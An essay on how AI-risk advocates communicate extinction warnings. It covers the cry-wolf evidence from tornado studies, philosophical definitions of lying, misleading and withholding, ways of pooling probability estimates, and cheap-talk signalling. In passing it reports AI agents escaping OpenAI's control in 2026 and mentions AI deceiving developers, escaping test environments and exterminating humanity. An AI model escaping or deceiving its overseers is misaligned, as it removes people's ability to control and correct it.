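Warnings of extinction from AI have not drawn large crowds. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The same article cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

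John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, told Transformer that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants them to seek out people who are upset about their children or about a data center behind the local school. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the industry will always have more money than the safety movement, so the movement needs the votes and numbers of people who already have a grievance. He also thinks that investors and executives who answer to nobody are causing both these grievances and the larger danger.

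Sherman's own history doesn't fit his theory very well. He says he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which warned of extinction about as directly as anyone has. Choosing milder subjects also didn't make him speak more mildly. The Center for AI Safety parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

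The PauseAI campaigner who got no response from 80,000 opponents of AI art had started with the same theory as Sherman, which was modeled on veganism. People who give up meat for the sake of the environment often come to share the moral concern for animals. The campaigner dropped the theory but continued to use topical protests. When PauseAI demonstrated against Google DeepMind for breaking promises it had made at a summit in Seoul, the signs, speeches and even a comic sketch all presented extinction as a main reason the promises mattered.

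The theory depends on people joining over one harm and later accepting a bigger one. PauseAI's attempt failed at the first step, so it can't show whether people who joined would later have changed their minds, and Sherman and McCoy give no figures on that either. Experiments are better evidence of which harms get people to act than one campaigner's unsuccessful year.

Leicht worries that if the recruiting succeeds, new members who came because of jobs or electricity bills will want laws about those issues. A politician can then satisfy a general demand for AI regulation without doing anything about loss of control. He prefers small groups with a narrow cause of their own, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Safety advocates could work with such a group on one bill at a time without expecting to convert anybody. McCoy regards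 this kind of caution as a refusal to do politics. He says Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and whichever constituencies are organized will shape the result.

### Warnings that seem to fail

The boy who cried wolf was lying, but people now use the phrase for any warning that comes to nothing, including honest warnings about unlikely events. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) retells the fable with a boy who honestly warns of a 5 percent chance. The villagers treat this as a prediction that a wolf will come, call him an alarmist when none does, and have dropped their precautions by the time one arrives. Dropping them was a mistake if a wolf does enough damage. If an attack does a hundred times as much harm as a needless trip up the hill, the trip is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 percent. At 5 percent it is worthwhile even though the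 villagers will find no wolf nineteen times out of twenty.

This arithmetic assumes that people will keep responding to warnings after false alarms, and moderates doubt that they will. In 2023 one advocate was pleased but uneasy that so many politicians had begun to talk about extinction. The advocate asked others to imagine that by 2028 AI had brought benefits and some ordinary harms, but humanity had not died out. The warnings of 2023 would then look silly just as the dangerous period began. Several people replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would laugh. So far they look more right than wrong, given that AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control in 2026. Another, gloomier reply was that people who enjoy a technology that seems harmless will conclude that its critics invented the danger.

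Fear of looking foolish affects people who might warn. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers and AI researchers. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but enormous risks because they expected others to blame them for alarmism and waste if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when the risk was speculative and when they would be the only one warning, conditions that largely applied to AI researchers before 2023. The experiments measured what warners expect, though, and audiences may be more forgiving. The results also suggest that some advocates who say they are protecting the cause are partly protecting themselves. Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously.

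How much credibility a speaker should lose after a failed warning depends on exactly what they said. Suppose one forecaster put the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10 percent, another put it at 90 percent, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first gave this outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1, so it favors the first by 9 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be 90 percent confident in the first, if one of the two was right. A forecaster who said 40 percent should lose much less credibility. They gave the outcome a probability of 0.6, so it favors the 10 percent forecaster over them by only 1.5 to 1.

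MIRI's central claim, by contrast, is that everyone will die *if* anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Suppose one person puts the chance of death given superintelligence at 95 percent, another puts it at 5 percent, and nobody builds it for ten years. Both expected humanity to survive in that case, so its survival isn't evidence for one estimate over the other.

A decade without catastrophe may still count against what advocates said about timing. Someone who gave superintelligence a 90 percent chance of arriving within the decade, and human extinction a 95 percent chance if it did, left only a 14.5 percent chance of avoiding extinction in that time (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). That person deserves to lose credibility on timing, though the claim about what superintelligence would do remains untested. Bourgon's 2023 statement to the Senate forum was safer because it said that the systems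 of the time posed no threat of extinction.

Voters who hear a conditional warning could easily remember "everyone dies" and forget the "if." Moderates can also fairly point out that a year without catastrophe never refutes such a warning. Nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction, so the public record of people who make such forecasts will contain only misses. Blunt advocates can partly fix this by forecasting earlier signs, such as AI systems that deceive their developers or escape from test environments, and accepting being judged on the results.

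The best evidence on how real audiences respond to false alarms comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared parts of the United States where different shares of warnings had proved false. Using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and holding other factors constant, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raises expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. But they also found that longer warning times saved lives on about the same scale. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by warning more often to catch more tornadoes, or by warning less often to avoid false alarms.

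Later work makes the mechanism less clear. About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents knew little about the true ratio and overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Those who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to take shelter. These results conflict with an earlier survey, which found that county ratios did predict how people responded. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are harder to misreport than one's own behavior, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways a statistical model doesn't account for.

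In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington, false alarms made people less willing to follow later weather warnings, PreventionWeb reports. But people trusted and followed warnings more when they included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). For the advocate who thinks extinction is 40 percent likely, this favors saying "40 percent" over both "a serious risk" and "everyone dies."

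Few details of the weather studies carry over to AI. A tornado warning is over within hours, heeding it means spending a short time in a basement, and anyone in Oklahoma will hear many of them. The warning about AI has gone on for years without resolving, and heeding it would require governments to give up something worth trillions. The weather studies make it reasonable to expect that people will lose some trust if warnings about AI go unfulfilled, but they don't show how much.

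### Amodei's complaint about "doomers"

Besides arguing for small laws, Amodei blames blunt advocates for making them harder to pass. He tells readers to avoid "doomerism," meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the danger. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top," often through sensational social media accounts. He says they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In his view, a backlash was clearly coming, and by 2025 politicians had shifted their focus to AI's opportunities just as the real danger approached. A footnote says Anthropic kept to the same cautious message whether or not concern about risk was popular.

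The timing fits Amodei's account, but he gives no evidence that the doomers caused the swing. The money that he blames for the rejection of modest rules could explain the swing on its own. He also observes that the public, unlike policymakers, is still very worried, which would be surprising if wild talk had discredited the subject.

Amodei also disagrees with the pessimists on substance. They argue that training an AI on many different tasks will teach it to seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that in practice models have a jumble of humanlike motives. Yet he calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" and describes ways an AI might exterminate humanity, for instance because it concludes that it is playing a video game. These alarming passages come well into the essay, and he gives no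 figure for how likely any of this is.

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, replied that Amodei's essay opens with "strawmen" of what seems to be Yudkowsky and Soares's position, and that Amodei kept readers from checking by not naming them. He has a point about inevitability, since Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can survive by not building superintelligence and wrote their book to bring that about. But Amodei also rejects their claim about what will happen if somebody does build it. Bensinger also asked why, if believing in doom is self-fulfilling, as Amodei wrote, it isn't self-fulfilling for the head of a leading AI company to say that the United States and China cannot agree to stop.

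Bensinger's larger charge is that there is a "candor gap" between the essay's scariest paragraphs and Anthropic's average public statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it. When an interviewer asked Amodei for a number, he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," a phrase Bensinger doubts outsiders understand. Anthropic's front page carries no warning. Bensinger also quotes remarks to lawmakers in which Amodei called long-term risks "abstract and distant" and suggested approaching them indirectly, by practicing on nearer ones. Weighting by prominence seems the right test, since most people will never read a 20,000-word essay, but Bensinger didn't do the weighting, and the cheerful message he presents as typical is a parody he wrote.

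Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" while trying to look like the sensible middle. Bensinger also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who wished Amodei had separated what a reasonable government should do from what is possible with so little political will. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei would support very strong action if there were political will for it. Amodei nearly confirms this by citing backlash as a reason not to ask for extreme measures, so his requests, at least, look partly strategic.

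### How many moderates are holding back?

Amodei may well be stating his real view of the danger rather than softening it. Shlegeris thinks Amodei's estimate is badly wrong, but believes he really does put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 percent. This is compatible with the 25 percent figure, which also covers disasters that people cause with AI.

In the comments on Soares's 2025 essay, Shlegeris and Soares had already disagreed about how common softening is. Soares suggested that advocates who spend their days debating whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent come to see themselves as uncertain. When an official asks how bad things look, they convey that uncertainty and forget to mention that they are quite sure the race is reckless. Shlegeris said he knew nobody who lacked conviction in front of officials for that reason, and thought it mattered more that so many people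 with safety concerns were employed by AI companies. Another commenter found it hard to believe that he knew nobody like this, because people so rarely speak with full conviction when the stakes feel high. Someone else pointed out that Shlegeris had rejected only one explanation for timidity and might accept others.

Soares said that in his meetings with officials, most people held back, and colleagues were openly surprised when someone spoke plainly and it went well. Another participant guessed that advocates sound unsure because they fear their position is unpalatable. The commenter with a 25 percent credence said their own doubt was real. All of them were generalizing from people they knew, so their accounts may differ because they knew different people.

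No one has counted how many advocates moderate their warnings sincerely and how many do so strategically, and the answer surely depends on the group. Among AI researchers, sincere moderation is probably the norm, since on one wording of the 2023 survey half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent or less. People who warn officials about AI for a living probably give higher estimates, and so have more to hold back. When the argument resumed in 2026, Bensinger accused people in and around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, of years of "soft-pedaling." Shlegeris, who talks regularly with people who worked on AI risk there in 2022 and have since left, said that they had been reasonably honest in public and that Bensinger didn't really know many of them. He granted that some effective altruists equivocate. Bensinger apologized for seeming to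 criticize everyone there, but not for the charge itself.

Bensinger had already misread at least one moderate. After the philosopher William MacAskill criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a short review on X, Bensinger thought MacAskill was largely content with how things were going. Shlegeris was shocked and asked what Bensinger had made of MacAskill's statement that the risk of AI takeover was "enormously important." Bensinger said he had barely noticed the phrase, and that it might have been a polite way of describing a chance of 1 in 10,000. Shlegeris understood MacAskill's actual figure to be about 5 percent, which is 500 times as high. Replying to Bensinger's post, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill wrote that Bensinger had misunderstood him, but that he had some sympathy with the complaint that his review lacked alarm. He added that he was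 very happy to say, as he had not in the review, that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable and that the current situation was crazy.

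## Is it dishonest to say less than one believes?

In his review, MacAskill left out beliefs that he was happy to state once someone challenged him. Two years earlier, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture had argued that leaving out beliefs like these can be a form of lying. They had discussed a pause in AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and kept hearing that stopping progress toward artificial general intelligence would be best but was infeasible, and that asking for it would damage the speaker's credibility on smaller requests. The people who reasoned this way asked for what seemed feasible, chose their words tactically and avoided outright lies.

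Leahy and Alfour counted hiding a belief as lying if it would predictably lead other people to believe something false, whatever the person intended and however it felt to them. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if it lacks the protections to handle them. They believed many people who praised these policies in public thought in private that all AI progress should already have stopped.

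The false belief that most worried Leahy and Alfour was about expert opinion. When they asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue. Amodei had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Alfour argued that nobody could have described it that way if the people who privately wanted a halt had said so, and that each person who kept quiet made it harder for the next to speak.

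They also accused these people of "lying for personal gain," because keeping quiet preserved their influence. A commenter who agreed with most of the essay pointed out that readers would take this phrase to mean selfishness, though the accused might want influence only to make the world safer. The phrase fails the essay's own test because it predictably leads people to believe something false.

### Asking for the second-best policy

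The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the word "lie." Its writer thought "mislead" would have been accurate, and that by choosing a harsher word Leahy and Alfour had forced their opponents to defend something that sounded indefensible. The writer added that campaigning for a policy one considers second best is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misstate their preference elsewhere.

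Thomas Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* helps explain why this seems right. Carson lists conditions that are together enough to make a statement a lie, and one of them is that the speaker assures others, openly or implicitly, that the statement is true. Someone who proposes a $15 minimum wage gives no assurance that $15 is their ideal, and legislators, who regularly bargain, don't assume that it is.

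A LessWrong commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay compared advocates of modest AI rules to people who campaign for cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better still. But everyone knows that disarmament campaigners would like world peace, and the commenter conceded that there was probably less common knowledge about AI. This weakens the comparison a good deal, because in 2023 few legislators would have guessed that a person asking for safety tests wanted the whole industry to stop.

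The same commenter gave rough figures to show that a pause isn't always the policy that worried people privately prefer. They put the chance of doom at 35 percent overall, and at 25 percent if a US executive order had paused scaling in 2024. Their estimate fell to 5 percent with a good regulatory agency enforcing something like responsible scaling policies, and to 3 percent with an international halt to all AI progress, including hardware, for ten years or more. A person with these beliefs could campaign for the agency without hiding much, because it would reduce the risk almost as much as the full halt and far more than the executive order.

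Leahy and Alfour had accused Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence" on the subject, and had said that anyone could easily prove them wrong by writing down their own beliefs. Christiano replied with *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), a post he said he had written the week before. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought that very good scaling policies, if governments enforced them internationally, might cut the risk tenfold but would still leave a lot of risk. He also worried that the word "responsible" could give people a false sense of security.

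Three days after the essay, Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, was helping to get companies to adopt scaling policies, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He had not decided whether to campaign for any particular policy, but he feared that people would mistake his silence for opposition to things he supported, a gentler version of Leahy and Alfour's complaint.

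Karnofsky also showed why "I support a pause" can mislead. He wanted a worldwide halt that covered hardware and algorithms as well as training. He would probably have welcomed a US law against training larger models, even without international enforcement. But he thought a poorly enforced executive order, which the next president might cancel, would be bad, partly because developers could then race ahead faster than before.

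Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether everyone should state their ideal policy. One feared this would become a purity test, like making climate scientists declare that ending capitalism would stop climate change. Another replied that a person can say "this would solve the problem" and "this is what I think we should try" together, and that the first isn't an endorsement. This reader wanted both statements in every detailed policy proposal, though not on bumper stickers. That seems a fair standard for written proposals, since it takes only a sentence or two and Karnofsky met it. It will be harder for an advocate with a few minutes to speak.

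### Lying, misleading and withholding

Most philosophers who write about lying would agree with the critics about what counts as a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), there is no universally accepted definition, but the traditional one has four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. On this definition, people cannot lie by saying nothing, so "lies of omission" are not lies.

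People can mislead without lying. The philosopher Jennifer Saul illustrated the difference in a talk on statistics (*Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, 2021). She would be lying if she said "I'm an expert on statistics" to make people believe it. She could try to create the same false belief by truthfully saying that she had appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel.

Withholding is different again, because it may involve no attempt to make anyone believe anything. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts withholding as deception when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion. He adds that in deliberate deception the speaker must want this to happen. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay takes an iron supplement once a week and rarely mentions it. Most people the commenter meets presumably assume that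 they don't take one, so by the essay's definition the commenter is constantly lying.

Some writers define lying broadly enough to include silence. The encyclopedia cites the psychologist Paul Ekman, who counts withholding information as lying if the person intends to deceive. Leahy and Alfour went further and dropped the requirement of intent. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Alfour defined a lie as "anti-information," meaning communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepted that, under this definition, people can lie by accident and that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding.

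In *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, Alex Barber (2019) treats dishonesty as a category between lying and deception. A speaker is dishonest, in his sense, if they express something they know to be untrue, whether by stating it or by insinuating it. In one of his examples, a professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia writes a reference that praises only her English and her attendance. Every word is true, but the professor is telling the reader that she is a poor philosopher. Barber contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's example of a man who puts luggage outside his door so that his neighbors will think he is leaving on a journey. That man isn't dishonest in Barber's sense, because he deceives his neighbors without telling them anything.

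A legislator has asked the advocate with a 40 percent credence how bad things are. The advocate could give four answers, and which of them count as dishonest depends on which of these definitions is used.

| Answer | Traditional definition | Barber | Alfour |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40 percent" | Not a lie | Honest | Not a lie |
| "A serious risk" | Not a lie | Honest, unless the advocate means to convey that the risk is small | A lie if legislators predictably take it to mean a small risk |
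| "AI may help terrorists" | Not a lie | Dishonest if the advocate means to convey that this is the main danger | A lie if legislators predictably take this to be the main danger |
| "About 5 percent" | A lie | Dishonest | A lie |

"AI may help terrorists" is a worse answer than it looks. It would be complete if the legislator had asked about terrorism, but the legislator asked how bad things are. People answering that normally mention the worst thing they know of, so the answer implies that the advocate knows of nothing worse. The advocate is in much the same position as the professor who praised the student's attendance. "A serious risk" is easier to defend, since it names no smaller danger and the legislator can ask how serious the risk is.

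It is less clear whether misleading someone is any better than lying to them. The advocates whom Leahy and Alfour criticized thought it was better, and said in their defense that they never stated things they didn't believe. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul argues that misleading is morally no better than lying when the motive and the result are the same, except in very special contexts. Barber explains her reasoning by comparison with violence, where we ask whether someone acted in self-defense, not whether they used a knife or a gun.

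Barber replies that the method does sometimes matter. It matters whether I ask for your bicycle or take it in the night, even if I end up with it either way. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, defends the traditional view that lying is worse than misleading. Language works because people generally follow a convention of saying what they believe. Berstler argues that liars, unlike people who merely mislead, break this convention and so treat others unfairly. *Better lie* argues in its abstract that misleading is usually worse, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker must mean and so abuses a greater trust.

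If Saul is right, Leahy and Alfour used the wrong word for something that is as bad as lying. But her argument applies only to people who set out to create a false belief, not to an advocate who hasn't mentioned extinction, or one who would correct a legislator's mistake if they noticed it.

### Questions, and people who rely on the answer

One LessWrong commenter had interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. The commenter guessed that many of them argued for regulation by citing AI-designed bioweapons, which they did fear, but worried more about an AI takeover, which they seldom mentioned. The commenter did not consider this lying. But it would be a lie if an official asked one of them directly about takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed.

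One commenter replied with the example of a Senate hearing where Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said, "I don't know. I think it's a really difficult question," then recommended outside testing, audits and controls on where computing power goes. The commenter thought this answer didn't match Matheny's beliefs. Another commenter was somewhat disappointed by the answer but thought it was a stretch to call it lying.

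Nobody in the exchange could show what Matheny believed, and "I don't know" may have been exactly right. But almost anyone could truthfully give that answer, including an advocate with a 40 percent credence, because nobody can calculate this probability. The advocate would still be hiding something the senator had asked for. "I don't know, but my guess is 40 percent" would be just as modest and much more informative.

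An advocate could also decline to answer. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky explains why this rarely keeps a secret. Someone who says "I can't confirm or deny what I was doing last night" only after nights when they helped a fugitive soon gives themselves away. To avoid this, they would have to say it after ordinary nights too, which is hardly practical. An advocate who readily estimates the risk of bioweapons but refuses to estimate the risk of extinction has likewise told the legislator something. An advocate who never gives numbers can decline without misleading anybody.

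The duty to volunteer a belief seems to depend on who is relying on the speaker. The commenter with the iron supplements wanted frontier AI to stop advancing, but doubted that keeping quiet about it did much harm, and wondered whether only influential voices on AI had a duty to say so. Officials don't consult most people. But suppose a legislator has no other adviser on AI, must vote next week, and would vote differently on learning that the advocate's estimate was 40 percent. An advocate who knows this and talks only about terrorists is making the legislator's decision for them.

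The commenter who had done the interviews worried about this on a larger scale, because some advisers thought that superintelligence might transform the planet by 2028 and held back from telling the officials who could do something about it. The commenter admitted that people closer to government might be right to fear losing credibility, and had heard secondhand of someone in Washington who did lose standing by speaking openly. habryka and OliviaJ discuss the same tension in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. OliviaJ still thought that people who hide their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else.

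Pressing other people to hide their beliefs is harder to defend than hiding one's own. The interviews suggested that established policy staff were wary of newcomers, because an amateur who wastes a congressional aide's time can spoil a good proposal for the next group that brings it. The commenter thought this danger was real, but suspected that it had also created pressure to reveal less. An advocate may have good reasons for discretion, but those reasons don't justify punishing a colleague for speaking honestly.

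### Do scientists owe more than campaigners?

A witness in court swears to tell the whole truth. One of Alfour's critics argued that omissions can't be lies, because otherwise the oath wouldn't need the word "whole". Even if that is right, the oath shows that people can take on a duty to volunteer what they know. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought that scientists had made a similar promise.

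Schneider described the problem in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine, and opponents have quoted parts of it against him ever since. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to him the sentence "Scientists should consider stretching the truth," which he had never said. Schneider replied in APS News, a publication of the American Physical Society, and printed the whole passage. He had said that scientists are ethically bound to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts and caveats, but that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. So, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios," simplify, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest,"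 and he hoped that meant "being both."

Schneider said that he had been complaining about soundbites, because nobody gets enough time in the media to explain either all the caveats or all the threats. He recommended that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the rest. The full passage clearly isn't advice to lie, but it does present leaving out doubts as something a scientist may have to do, and Schneider leaves each person to judge how much to omit.

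In Schneider's bind, the temptation is to leave out doubts and sound more alarming. Moderates who warn about AI are tempted to leave out the alarming part instead, because they think it will drive away their audience. Blunt advocates are closer to Schneider's position, since they have to fit a frightening scenario and a long list of qualifications into a short interview. His remedy of longer writings helps both groups only if people read them. A legislator who hears an advocate talk about terrorists has no reason to look for that advocate's essay on extinction.

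The philosopher Stephen John rejects the duty that Schneider took for granted. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, he uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that claiming they do is politically dangerous. His reason, quoted in *To better enable others to avoid being misled when trying to learn* (O'Rourke, 2018), is that public trust properly rests on institutions that enforce good standards of evidence, not on the sincerity of individual scientists. A climate scientist who privately doubts a well-established finding but reports it anyway is insincere, yet the public learns something reliable. If people think that trustworthy science requires complete openness from every scientist, opponents can discredit sound results by exposing ordinary private disagreements.

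John still holds that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking," which roughly means letting what they would like people to believe decide what they say. This makes his argument less useful to moderates than its title suggests. He might support a researcher who expects catastrophe but tells a senator that the median answer in a survey was 5 percent. But an advocate who says "about 5 percent" because 40 would sound extreme is speaking wishfully. John also expects institutions to hold scientists' claims to a common standard of evidence, and AI has no institution that does this, since surveys of researchers only collect their guesses about extinction.

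Others think John concedes too much to experts. Moore (2018), replying to him, cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90 percent of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this. Moore uses the case to point out that experts often distrust lay people as much as lay people distrust them. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position and derives experts' duties of communication from the trust people place in them.

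The doctors had an official role, their patients relied on them, and many patients must have asked. A government adviser paid to assess the dangers of AI is in a similar position, but a campaigner is not, since officials know that campaigners choose what to emphasize. So the same remark about terrorists could be ordinary advocacy from the campaigner and a failure of duty from the adviser.

### What is a person's full credence?

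Blunt candor requires advocates to state the full probability they assign to extinction, but a person can have two probabilities in mind. One is based on the arguments alone. The other is their all-things-considered credence, in which they also give weight to the views of informed people who disagree.

Suppose that an advocate's own study of the arguments points to a 90 percent chance of extinction. A colleague knows the same arguments, and the advocate trusts the colleague's judgment exactly as much as their own, but the colleague says 5 percent. The obvious compromise is the simple average:

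(90 + 5) / 2 = 47.5 percent

Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 90 percent is 9 to 1 and 5 percent is 1 to 19. Averaging the logarithms of two odds gives the same result as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(9 × 1/19) ≈ 0.69

Odds of 0.69 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.69 / 1.69, or about 41 percent.

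Here the methods differ by less than seven percentage points, but they can differ far more when someone is nearly certain. If the colleague says 0.1 percent instead of 5, the simple average falls only to about 45 percent, while the log-odds average falls to about 9. This is because the colleague's probability changes by only about five percentage points, but the colleague's odds against extinction lengthen about fiftyfold, from 19:1 to 999:1. The results also depend on the number of colleagues. With two colleagues at 5 percent and all three people weighted equally, the simple average is about 33 percent and the log-odds average about 23.

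The advocate may also stay at 90 percent after deciding that the colleague isn't an equal after all, perhaps because the colleague has never answered the main argument. That can be reasonable, but it is less convincing if the advocate finds the same defect in everyone who disagrees.

So an advocate who sincerely wants to state their full credence could defend 90, 47.5 or 41 percent. If they would bet at 41 percent, telling a legislator "I think there is a 90 percent chance" would be a lie on the traditional definition, and it would exaggerate the risk. But they can honestly say, "My own reading of the arguments gives 90 percent. Someone I trust just as much says 5, and if I had to bet I would say about 41."

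The labeled version is also more useful than the compromise alone. If the advocate and the colleague both report 41 percent, the legislator sees two experts who agree and cannot tell that one finds the arguments for doom overwhelming and the other hardly believes them. The legislator may then average these answers with those of other experts who have also consulted each other, and so count some people's opinions several times. Personal estimates show where the experts disagree and let the legislator ask each of them about it.

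An advocate who has several defensible numbers and doesn't label them can choose whichever suits the audience, such as 41 percent for a senator and 90 percent for a worried donor. Schneider urged scientists who give probabilities to say which are objective and which are subjective, and to explain their basis. Every estimate of extinction from AI is subjective, so an advocate who follows this advice would say "my estimate is" rather than "the risk is."

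### Sincere certainty can mislead

An advocate who says flatly that AI will kill everyone, and believes it, isn't lying on the traditional definition, but can still give a legislator a false belief about what experts think. People usually talk this way about things that experts have settled, such as whether smoking causes cancer, so the legislator may assume that AI researchers agree with the advocate. They don't, as the median of 5 percent on one question in the 2023 survey shows. The advocate could prevent this misunderstanding by adding that many researchers put the risk far lower, and explaining why he or she thinks they are mistaken.

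Saul's term "negligent falsehood" fits false statements that people make carelessly, without wishing to deceive. Nobody yet knows whether "everyone will die" is false, but people can already judge how careful a speaker has been, for example by asking whether they have looked for the best objections and mentioned the conditions on which their forecast depends.

Blunt advocates who accept Leahy and Alfour's standard have a larger problem, because under it a sincere statement can still be a lie. Alfour describes a coworker who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row, promising each time that the next one was certain. Alfour counts the fifth promise as a lie even if the coworker believed it, since anyone with that record should have been less confident. By the same reasoning, an advocate who sincerely overstates the case for doom is lying as much as one who understates it.

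Candor doesn't require certainty. Karnofsky gave a very wide range, between 10 and 90 percent, for the risk of a world run by misaligned AI if developers build sufficiently advanced systems soon. He still said plainly that the risk was above 10 percent and that this was enough for him to want the world to pause.

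## What do listeners learn when they suspect that advocates adjust their message?

Even if softening isn't wrong, it affects what people can learn from experts, including people who know it happens. Suppose half of all advocates put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent and the other half put it at 80 percent. A legislator who knows this meets one advocate but can't tell which estimate that advocate holds.

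If every advocate says "perhaps 10 percent," a trusting legislator believes 10. A legislator who knows they all say this learns nothing from it and has to fall back on the average of their actual credences, (5 + 80) / 2 = 42.5 percent, which none of them holds. Meeting more advocates won't help, because they will all say the same thing.

| What advocates say | Trusting legislator believes | Legislator who knows the pattern believes |
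|---|---|---|
| Everyone says 10 | 10 | 42.5 |
| Those at 5 say 5, those at 80 say 10 | 5 or 10 | 5 or 80 |
| Half of those at 80 say 80, everyone else says 10 | 10 or 80 | 30 or 80 |
| Everyone tells the truth | 5 or 80 | 5 or 80 |
| Everyone says 80 | 80 | 42.5 |

When only the worried advocates soften, listeners who know about the softening understand "10 percent" to mean 80, and only those who don't know are misled. In the third case, which is probably closest to real life, some worried advocates speak plainly while others sound like their calmer colleagues. An informed legislator who hears "10 percent" will then guess 30, even if the advocate's credence is really 5. Strategic moderation therefore makes it harder for sincere moderates to be believed.

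Real listeners also have to guess how many advocates are softening their message and by how much, and they can guess badly, as Bensinger did with MacAskill.

If everyone tells the truth, the legislator learns what each advocate thinks. After meeting twenty of them, the legislator also knows that the advocates are deeply divided, and can ask each side why it thinks the other is wrong.

### Why truthful reporting can unravel

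Candor helps the legislator only if advocates have no reason to exaggerate. Suppose the legislator will support a strict law only if he thinks the chance of extinction is above 50 percent. An advocate who thinks the chance is 5 percent may want the same law, because even a 5 percent chance of extinction is terrible. If the legislator believes whatever advocates say, this advocate can get the law by claiming the chance is 80 percent.

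Other advocates who believe the risk is 5 percent can do the same. Once the legislator realizes that everyone says 80 percent regardless of what they believe, the estimate falls back to 42.5 percent, the same as when everyone softened their warnings. The legislator then rejects the law, and advocates who believe the risk is 80 percent can no longer change that by telling the truth.

Economists call such messages cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener cannot verify them. In Crawford and Sobel's model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows a number that a receiver doesn't, such as the size of a risk. After getting the sender's message, the receiver takes an action that affects them both. Both reason perfectly and know how far their wishes differ. Crawford and Sobel proved that if their wishes do differ, the sender will, in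 effect, report only a range that contains the number. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

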